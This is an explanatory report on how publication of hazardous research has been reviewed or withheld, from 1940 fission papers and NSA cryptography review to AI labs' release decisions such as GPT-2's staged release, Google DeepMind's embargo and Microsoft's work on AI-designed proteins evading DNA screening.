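One paper from that spring shows why a second opinion is useful even to an expert. In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a letter he had written for the *Physical Review* about getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium. He thought it was too speculative to do harm but asked whether he should withhold it. Weart, in his list of discoveries that stayed unpublished, credits Turner with the idea that a reactor could turn uranium into plutonium, the material later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner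 had just reviewed nearly a hundred papers on the subject, but he still underestimated the importance of his own.

The same list includes the finding at Columbia that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor to work. The reference list for Weart's Physics Today article includes a captured German report from January 1941 on how graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs neutrons, so German physicists were still making their own measurements months after the Americans had an answer. It is much harder to say how much this delayed them.

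In his official history, Smyth judged the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication" and congratulated scientists on their complete cooperation. But it may have been tested as a purely voluntary arrangement for only months. Columbia signed the first contract from the government's new defence research committee in November 1940. Most American physicists moved into war work, and the number of papers sent to Breit's group fell almost to nothing. TIME reported that there was so little new research outside secret projects that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

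Authors had to wait years for credit. On 5 March 1946, Tate forwarded a group of withheld papers for publication and warned the president of the American Physical Society that they might attract criticism (APS News, 2024). The journal printed them that year.

The American physicists' silence may also have alerted the Soviets to work on a bomb. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron striking them. In a common version of the story, Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. The evidence for this is indirect. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a book by the physicist Herbert York, who quotes Igor Golovin, a biographer of the Soviet project's leader. Golovin said that the complete lack of any American response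 to the discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under development. He was describing Soviet opinion in general and called the silence only one of the reasons. Still, a committee that stops every paper on a subject risks alerting careful readers to that subject.

### Threats and secrecy orders in cryptography

The US government had little reason to worry about academic work on codes before the 1970s because most of the expertise was inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key.

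In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's work and was organising a conference at Cornell University that October. He warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution under arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

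Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that the lawyer thought publication was legal and said the university would defend Hellman, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if he lost. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had planned to present papers at Cornell. After talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them. The government took no action. Hellman had previously asked NSA staff which topics he should avoid, and they refused to tell him.

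That same October, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied through a foundation for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on it under the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government suppress the contents of a patent application. If Davida explained the principles to anyone but federal agents, he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, end date or way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order, which Reason's *Data Privacy* traces to the NSA, for a cheap voice scrambler. Widely reported protests followed, and the government lifted both orders within the year.

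The agency's legal options were weak. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. Pierce (1984) explains in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that this opinion did not bind the government. Inman tried to get a new law, but his bill was "dead on arrival", according to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs. He then turned to voluntary review, and the researchers who agreed to it had recently seen what the government might do if they refused.

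### Sixty days to review a result

The NSA had more influence over projects that depended on public money. From 1977, the National Science Foundation (NSF) sent the agency cryptography proposals for comment, but the NSF would not accept an objection without reasons.

Checking proposals has limited use because researchers don't yet know what they will find. The NSA approved a funding application from Ronald Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, a public-key system that later protected most encrypted internet traffic. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was too general for reviewers to spot the threat.

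In the summer of 1980 the NSA objected to new proposals from Rivest and Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors. It argued that publishing the likely results would seriously damage national security and offered to discuss paying for the work itself. The NSF funded Adleman anyway that December, but with a condition on publication.

Adleman had to tell the NSF immediately about any result that might need to be classified, and let it review the material before he published. The NSF could not classify anything itself, so it would pass the material to an agency that could. Adleman had to wait up to 60 days for the government's decision. If it classified the result, he had to help secure his notes and papers.

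When Rivest's turn came, MIT objected that the clause conflicted with its own policy and was unnecessary, because MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated new wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981. The clause gave the government a definite right to delay publication and a definite deadline. But it relied on researchers to recognise which results might be dangerous, and Turner's 1940 letter shows how easily an expert can get that wrong.

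### The scheme of 1981

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

The group first considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge whether secrecy was needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. Wallerstein describes the trial they recommended.

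1. The NSA consults the relevant technical societies and decides which areas of research it wants to see.
2. An author working in one of those areas sends the manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA returns it promptly, with any proposed changes, cuts or delay, and explains them "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
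5. The author and the journal make the final decision. Neither has to take part in the scheme or comply with a request.

Authors sent their papers to both places at once, so they lost little time if the NSA had no objection. They could appeal to a committee outside the agency, though not outside the government. But the NSA could keep its reasons secret, so an author might have to argue against an objection without knowing what it was.

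Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought it too difficult to separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls. Pierce later reported that the NSA, faced with widespread non-cooperation, threatened to enforce restrictive laws. That somewhat supports Davida's fear of compulsion, although the scheme stayed voluntary.

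The NSA also had complaints. It disliked the precedent the scheme set and worried about journals processing a paper while its staff were still reading it. Most of all, it feared that a single "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might be published and do serious damage. It expected this risk to grow as private companies drew more people into the field.

### How many papers went to the NSA?

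When Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It thought two had implications for national security, and those involved resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction.

Two years later, Pierce argued that the scheme had failed, quoting the writer James Bamford's view that the researchers it was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it. This is hard to reconcile with the count of 46 papers. Cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 would be nearly half of one year's output or about a quarter of two years'. But some of those papers may have come from places like MIT, which had been sending its work to the agency anyway. Nobody seems to have counted the papers that authors chose not to submit, so the participation rate is unknown.

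The only later figure appears to be in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989), where an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93% of the papers it received. She did not say how many it received. The early figures work out at about 96%, so the share of papers that worried the NSA may have risen slightly, or the agency may have been counting differently.

The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reported that the procedure was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes over the years, and that academic research had apparently suffered no long-term chilling effect. But Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers used the system for about a decade before it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Both accounts could be true if the procedure remained available after most authors had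 stopped using it.

None of these figures measures harm prevented. The papers the NSA cleared might never have been dangerous, and a researcher with a dangerous paper might not have submitted it. Inman later concluded that he had overestimated the danger. People adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had expected, so the NSA lost less of its ability to read foreign messages. He said that if he faced the decision again, he would be more interested in how quickly researchers could provide systems to protect companies' information. If the NSA had won the compulsory powers it wanted, it might have delayed those systems. Wallerstein had warned in 1982 that too much secrecy could leave businesses open to fraud and sabotage.

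### Merkle's paper at Xerox

In 1989 a dispute arose over work by a private company. Merkle, one of the students who had stood on the stage at Cornell, was now a researcher at Xerox in California. His paper "A Software Encryption Function" described ways for ordinary computers to encrypt data quickly without special hardware. John Gilmore, the independent computer consultant who later published it, said the work was neither classified nor sponsored by the government. If so, the NSA had no grant condition to use.

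Xerox said it had shown the paper to government officials while applying for a licence to export a program, so the paper seems to have reached the government through export control rather than the 1981 scheme. Xerox held the paper back. Its executives told Markoff that the NSA had reviewed the paper and said it would prefer that the company not publish, but the NSA's spokeswoman said the agency had no record of a review.

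Xerox's reasons are disputed. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, a message to an online discussion group, Gilmore (1989) attributed the decision to a threat by the NSA, a major customer of one Xerox division, to take its business elsewhere. Merkle replied in the same group that the NSA had never suggested any adverse effect on Xerox, and that he fully supported the company's choice. Xerox's head of research called it a business decision unrelated to pressure from the agency. These denials may be accurate, but a company that sells to an agency has a reason to please it even without a threat.

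Xerox's restraint achieved little, because people outside the company already had the draft. Merkle had sent it to several colleagues for comment months earlier, with the company's permission, and one of them gave a copy to Gilmore. On 13 July 1989 Gilmore posted the text on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, and it went to more than 8,000 sites. He also offered printed copies for $10. Merkle said he was embarrassed and asked people to stop distributing it. Gilmore faced no criminal charges, and Xerox said it would not sue him.

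Some cryptographers in the discussion thought Gilmore had badly betrayed a colleague's trust. Others supported him, and a few said the paper was not original enough to justify suppressing it. In August *The New York Times* covered the dispute, so the attempt to restrict the paper ended up publicising it.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Wallerstein cautioned against copying the cryptography scheme without considering how unusual the field was. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject because it used cryptography in its own work, and it seldom saw a paper that would interfere with that work. He thought other areas of science lacked these advantages.

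**A small community.** AI research as a whole is not a small community, since a single large technology company can employ hundreds of AI researchers. Frontier model development is much more concentrated. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 notable models on Epoch AI's list for 2025. A few companies could agree on a common procedure more easily than thousands of scattered authors. But Alibaba is Chinese, and an American scheme would have as much trouble holding it to an agreement as Szilard had with Joliot.

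**A manageable number of papers.** No single agency could read every AI paper closely. It might be able to review the notable models, since there are 95 a year, about as many as the papers cryptographers were publishing in 1982. But it would still miss most papers on methods, including many that a small team could use to make something harmful. A scheme for reviewing papers would need to choose a narrow subject, such as models that help design viruses, much as the NSA was supposed to specify which areas it wanted to see.

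Earlier attempts at voluntary censorship also suggest keeping the scope narrow. Pierce notes that the Office of Censorship, created in 1941, listed specific kinds of military information and got good compliance. In 1954 the Commerce Department asked businesses not to send unclassified "strategic" data abroad, and that programme was largely ineffective. The United States was at war in the first case, so scope may not be the only reason for the difference.

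**A competent reviewer** is harder to find for AI. The NSA could compare a new paper with the codes it was breaking or protecting, though even it failed to foresee what Rivest's proposal would lead to. A reviewer of AI research might need to understand disease outbreaks for one paper and bank fraud for the next. AI companies know their own systems best, but they have commercial reasons to publish some results and hide others. The NSA also had a conflict of interest. Its work depended on reading other people's messages, so it was likely to give that work more weight than the public's need for encryption.

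Only about one in 23 of the early cryptography papers raised a concern, so taking part required little of most authors. There is no comparable count for AI. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expect publication to harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, which would mean more delays and disputes. Even if very few AI papers are harmful, a voluntary scheme could clear thousands of harmless ones and still miss the one that mattered, as the NSA worried would happen with a blockbuster cryptography paper.

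AI also lacks the gatekeeper that Breit relied on, the journal editor. In 1940 an American physicist needed a journal to share a result with colleagues, and its editor could ask for advice before printing it. AI researchers can post their papers and code online themselves, often before any editor has seen them. As Xerox found, sending a draft to even a few colleagues can make the work impossible to recall, so a review of AI research has to start inside the laboratory, before anyone sends out a copy.

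## How do AI companies and independent labs review their own research?

Companies usually keep their rules for reviewing research private. Outsiders know them mainly from decisions that a company chose to explain and from disputes that its staff made public.

Google's 2020 review process is one of the better known. Authors entered drafts in an internal approval system before submitting them to a conference or journal. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that reviewers needed two weeks. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a step for "sensitive topics" that year. Before writing about topics such as face analysis or software that sorts people by race or political affiliation, authors had to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations staff. Authors who disagreed with a decision could argue with their managers, but neither Google nor its critics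 described an independent appeal body like the one in the 1981 cryptography scheme.

OpenAI had handled GPT-2 more openly the year before, by giving its reasons in public at each stage.

### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by number of parameters, and the larger versions wrote more coherent text. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or mass-produce abusive posts. It therefore released the smallest first and used what it learned from each version to decide about the next.

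| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Released at the same stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI gave four universities and research centres early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, under a non-commercial contract or through a secure interface, but made the release decisions itself. In August 2019 it announced that it planned to release the largest version within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason to reconsider.

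The partners' findings were mixed. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version, since it would add little to what was already public. But judging by the same scores, most of the risk from convincing text had probably arrived with the version released in August. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, so it would miss about 50,000 of every million machine-written posts. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use might need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

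OpenAI's staff looked for misuse by monitoring websites and forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Most of these people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and their interest had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the original announcement had prompted the discussion, so the publicity about withholding the model may have drawn some would-be abusers to it.

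This is fair evidence about amateurs who talk in public, but much weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals, who don't plan on open forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by such groups. The evidence also doesn't show whether the delay prevented any misuse, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released all four versions in February.

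The delay gave OpenAI limited control. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. One was Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, who intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The two Brown students published theirs. By the time OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2 on 5 November (Synced, 2019), other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

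Opinions differed on whether the example deserved the attention. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied that when the stakes were higher, the field would need past cases to learn from, and would have to create them if none existed.

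A staged release can fail if the model's weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before it released the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A developer that wants months to study misuse before releasing a model's weights therefore needs to keep them secure during that time.

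### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In autumn 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, submitted a paper written with four Google colleagues and outside co-authors to an academic conference. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training data, and produce fluent text that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Google was building such models for its own products.

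In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and what exactly they had objected to. She offered to remove her name if Google answered and changed the process, and said she would otherwise agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Dean gave the company's side in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted the draft for review only a day before the conference deadline, and that a colleague had approved it without waiting for the reviewers. He said a wider group then read it and found that it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Many Google researchers didn't accept this. Nicolas Le Roux, who worked there, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and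 never for the quality of the literature review. Staff who supported Gebru said that last-minute submissions were common.

Both accounts could be partly true. "Stochastic Parrots" may have missed relevant work, and Google may have applied an unusually strict standard to it because it criticised an important technology. Reuters found other signs that Google was concerned about its image. A manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The review of "Stochastic Parrots" did not involve an information hazard, since nobody claimed that the paper would help a criminal.

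Google failed to suppress "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots." Its lead author, Emily Bender, worked at the University of Washington and didn't need Google's permission. The conference published the paper in March 2021, with a note that some of the seven authors had been required by their employer to remove their names. The dispute brought it far more readers than a conference paper usually gets.

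### Google DeepMind's rules of 2025

Google merged its main AI research groups into Google DeepMind in 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that the lab had made publishing much harder. Papers on generative AI that the lab considered "strategic" had to wait six months. Authors often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others.

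One current employee said that DeepMind had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile act in a feud between the companies. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said it publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy, as is customary in computer security. The same person said the new rules helped researchers, who had grown frustrated at spending time on papers that the company later rejected for strategic or competitive reasons. DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year.

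The evidence comes from unnamed people, some of whom had left and may have been unhappy with the company. But the company's defence confirms their central point, that DeepMind turns down some papers for competitive reasons. The disputed ChatGPT paper is harder to judge, because outsiders would have seen no paper for several months whichever side is right. If the employee is right, ChatGPT users lost a warning because of how it would have looked for Google to issue it. If the company is right, publication was only delayed until OpenAI repaired the flaw.

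### Independent labs that withhold by default

Independent safety labs have adopted stricter rules than the large companies, and for a different reason. They worry mainly that publishing a useful idea about AI will help someone build dangerously capable systems sooner.

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley funded mostly by donors, decided to keep most new results private by default. Nate Soares, its director at the time, announced that the institute would make exceptions usually because of "a specific anticipated safety upside". He argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance which insights will speed up AI development. He also wanted researchers to pursue ideas without worrying about whether they would be safe to share.

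MIRI could keep research private because its donors didn't tie funding to publications. But the donors then had little to judge the institute by. In December 2020, MIRI announced that the private research had made too little progress and that it was moving away from that research. Outsiders had no chance to find the problems earlier, and other labs could not learn much from the failure.

Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2, later co-founded Conjecture, a London company working on AI safety. In July 2022, Conjecture published its internal policy on information hazards, which has three levels of access. Staff can share "secret" information only with named people, "private" information within a defined group, and "public" information with anyone. The policy is mainly meant to contain ideas that might speed up the development of very capable AI. It applies from the time someone has an idea,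 unlike a review of finished papers. This addresses the problem Xerox had when it decided to withhold Merkle's draft, which colleagues were already passing around.

Anthropic, which both studies safety and sells frontier models, decides what to publish by subject. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said it generally doesn't publish work on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress, but publishes much of its safety research. This rule is easier to apply than judging the risk of each paper. But better training methods are also what competitors would most like to read about, so the rule would look much the same if Anthropic had adopted it for profit.

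### OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems. The company had begun training the model only on 28 August. It did not identify most of the problems or provide the proofs, and mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim.

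OpenAI asked several mathematicians to form an external advisory board. They instead set up an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with support from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI takes no payment and has no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nobody from OpenAI takes part in its discussions, and that members may speak freely in public, subject to "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

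AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. Laboratories that still run such tests should release significant results responsibly. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, that includes publishing promptly, disclosing the model, prompts and computing power, and not using the results as marketing.

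On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release also included computer-checkable versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used, and figures on how many problems were attempted. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours' work by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI told reporters that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). But it did not publish the prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

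OpenAI followed some of the group's advice but rejected its main request. It wrote that continuing to test internal models on mathematics was important for developing better tools for scientists. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, condemned the release for this reason. It called publishing over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this* reports that AGMAI fears a "two-tier" system in which laboratories with private models leave other mathematicians behind.

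This review was mostly about accuracy, credit and access, since few people could do harm with a proof in number theory. It is still useful evidence about publication review because both the advice and the release are public, so anyone can see where OpenAI departed from the advice. Nobody outside Google could do the same for its decisions.

### Publishing a trade secret

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Publishing such figures would usually help a company's competitors. Laboratories usually treat them as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times notes in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

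The measure is log-perplexity. A model reads a text that it has not seen in training and gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The evaluators take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, average these over the whole text, and reverse the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens. A lower value means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began solving major mathematical problems about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the third model.

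Pachocki wrote that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He expects new and unpredictable abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70.

Outside researchers began to analyse the numbers almost at once, including Cotra and Denain at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), they calculated from data on 13 models that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a laboratory's log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. The faster rate is important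 for anyone planning safeguards, and outsiders could not have calculated it while the data were secret.

They still can't check the measurements, because OpenAI used a private sample of its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubted this but thought it possible. OpenAI had also changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period, which can affect the scores. Other laboratories could help settle such questions by publishing comparable figures.

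### Safety, secrecy or reputation?

The main objection to internal review is that a company can use safety as an excuse to protect its profits or reputation, and outsiders can't tell when it does. For example, a paper on a better training method might help both criminals and competitors, so the company would have a commercial reason to withhold it even if it didn't care about misuse.

Companies sometimes admit that they withhold details for both commercial and safety reasons. OpenAI left the model's size, data and training methods out of its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". It didn't explain which details were dangerous and which were only commercially valuable, so readers can't tell how much it would have published if it had had no competitors.

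None of the cases in this section proves that a laboratory invented a danger to hide a commercial motive, but they support the objection to different degrees. Google's handling of "Stochastic Parrots" is good evidence that reviewers can restrict a paper that poses no security risk. DeepMind's embargo shows that a company will delay papers for commercial reasons, but the embargo is poor evidence of deception because the laboratory doesn't seem to have presented it as a safety measure. The evidence from GPT-2 is ambiguous. Withholding the model brought OpenAI a great deal of publicity, and the company set up a for-profit arm the following month, but it then released all four versions for free, including the one it could most easily have sold.

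Such proof would be hard to get because the evidence is usually in the withheld paper, but outsiders can look for indirect signs. A company mainly worried about misuse should be willing to show the work to qualified people who don't compete with it, as OpenAI did with its partners in 2019. It should also be more willing to publish defences than attacks, and should end a restriction when the danger has passed. A fixed delay for everything "strategic" fits a commercial motive better. A dangerous method doesn't become safe after six months, although defenders might use the time to prepare.

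Publishing something against one's own interests is another sign of sincerity. The perplexity figures seem to meet this test, though imperfectly, because they show investors that OpenAI is making rapid progress and support a proposal that would restrict its competitors as well. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would benefit from a limit based on perplexity, because other laboratories' scores are not public.

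Commercial motives can also make a company publish too much. In the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, more than 150 professors warned that AI developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports their concern that companies release results at a pace set by the market rather than by human review. Reviewing results only for danger would not address this problem. OpenAI's September announcement drew attention to its model for two weeks before anyone could examine most of the results.

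### What outsiders lose when a lab withholds research

Withholding a paper also prevents outsiders from correcting it. The mathematics release shows how quickly publication can expose errors. On 7 October, the day after OpenAI posted the manuscripts, it withdrew three because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. At that point, about 42% of the main results had computer-checkable proofs. Human readers had to check the rest, which they could do only once they had the text.

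Secrecy about methods causes a different problem, because a correct proof can still leave open how it was found and who deserves credit. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, the mathematician Peter Woit proposed in *A Modest Proposal* that researchers who use AI agents should have to explain exactly how they got their results. Experimental scientists already do this so that others can repeat and improve on their work. Woit also thought that publishing the prompts, training data and dates would help settle who deserved credit.

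The loss is more serious for research on a company's own risks. Governments and outside testers can examine a model before release, but they may not know about an experiment that worried the company's researchers. Outsiders may not know even basic facts about a laboratory's work. OpenAI disclosed that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agent effort for every day of human labour. Only OpenAI had the records to calculate this figure, and it could have chosen not to publish it.

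Laboratories that want to withhold some research could reduce these drawbacks in several ways. **Written criteria** would let authors argue that a decision was wrong and let outsiders notice when a laboratory applies an unannounced rule. OpenAI provided a small example in August 2019, when it stated what might stop the next GPT-2 release. Google's authors had no comparable standard, so they and their managers could disagree about whether reviewers should assess the literature review at all. The criteria would have to name particular dangers, because a rule as vague as "avoid harm" would permit almost any decision.

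A laboratory could also log its publication decisions, including who refused each paper, why, and when the laboratory will reconsider. An auditor could then count how many papers the laboratory had held back for safety and how many for competitive reasons, and read a sample to check whether the reasons were plausible. The public wouldn't have to see the papers. OpenAI's mathematics repository already keeps a public history of corrections. A log of refusals would be riskier for a laboratory, since lawyers might demand it in a lawsuit and journalists might obtain it. Reviewers who expected that could write reasons too bland to be useful.

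**Outside members** could challenge a decision before it takes effect. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford researchers, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. It argued that this would also reassure testers who feared losing access if they published unflattering results. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2, so they might reasonably have had that fear, but the Middlebury researchers still published findings that made the model look dangerous. Microsoft went somewhat further by letting an outside body control access to sensitive parts of a paper on toxin screening.

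Outside reviewers need to see the evidence and be free to disagree in public. AGMAI is free to disagree, and has publicly criticised the practice it was asked to advise on. It is less clear how much evidence it could see, since OpenAI controls the model and decides which results to show. A laboratory could promise its outside reviewers access to every paper it refuses to publish, and let them announce that they disagree with a refusal without revealing the paper's contents. The laboratory could still decline to publish, but outsiders would know that someone who had read the paper thought it should be published.

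## What can journals, conferences and outside reviewers do?

Journals and conferences can refuse to publish a paper, which a company's outside advisers cannot do. They can refuse a company's paper as easily as a university's, and the refusal matters in both cases because authors want the prestige of acceptance. Academics usually want it more, because they need papers in leading venues to get jobs and promotions. A company does not need acceptance and can post its work itself, as OpenAI did with its mathematics manuscripts.

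If a journal or conference refuses a paper, its authors can still describe the work on a company blog or post it as a preprint, a paper released before any journal has reviewed it. Editors therefore have less control than they did in 1940, when Breit's committee worked through them. A manuscript may have been public for months before an editor reads it.

Editors also get little help from the federal government, whose July 2026 policy only suggests that they consider reviewing risky work. In 2011 two teams, one American and one Dutch, engineered mutant forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus. A federal advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details, then changed its mind in March 2012, and both journals published. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that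 the board was supposed to give technical advice on difficult experiments but has not done so since that dispute, so an editor with a worrying manuscript has to find experts elsewhere.

### Microsoft's Paraphrase Project

The most complete recent example of a journal handling hazardous AI research began in October 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen out requests for the genes of dangerous proteins. Horvitz and Wittmann found that AI tools could design altered versions of the toxin ricin that the software missed. According to *Preventing the next bioweapon* in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, a White House biosecurity official arrived at the workshop holding their paper and told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't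 distribute it.

Microsoft treated the problem like a software flaw. It told DNA companies and a few government contacts, but kept the problem from the public while developers repaired the screening software. Wittmann said the first repair took a week or two. The group then extended its tests to 72 proteins, and around July 2024 it told members of the industry's international association about the weakness and the repairs. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues described the work publicly that December in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

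The general finding was a good candidate for publication by Shevlane and Dafoe's test, because a defence existed and companies could install it. However, WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, a public radio report, notes that the repaired software still missed a small fraction of the altered proteins. It was harder to decide what to do with the data and code behind the finding.

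Horvitz's team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted the team to publish everything so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted it to withhold anything that might help an attacker. The team left some sensitive details out of the manuscript it sent to *Science* and explained why.

The Tech reports that *Science* rejected this first version because its description was too vague to reproduce the study. On a Microsoft podcast, Horvitz said only that the peer reviewers had asked for some of the missing details. Both accounts may be right, since journals often reject a manuscript but invite the authors to revise it. Reviewers ordinarily ask for such details, but anything that helps a scientist repeat this study could also help someone misuse it.

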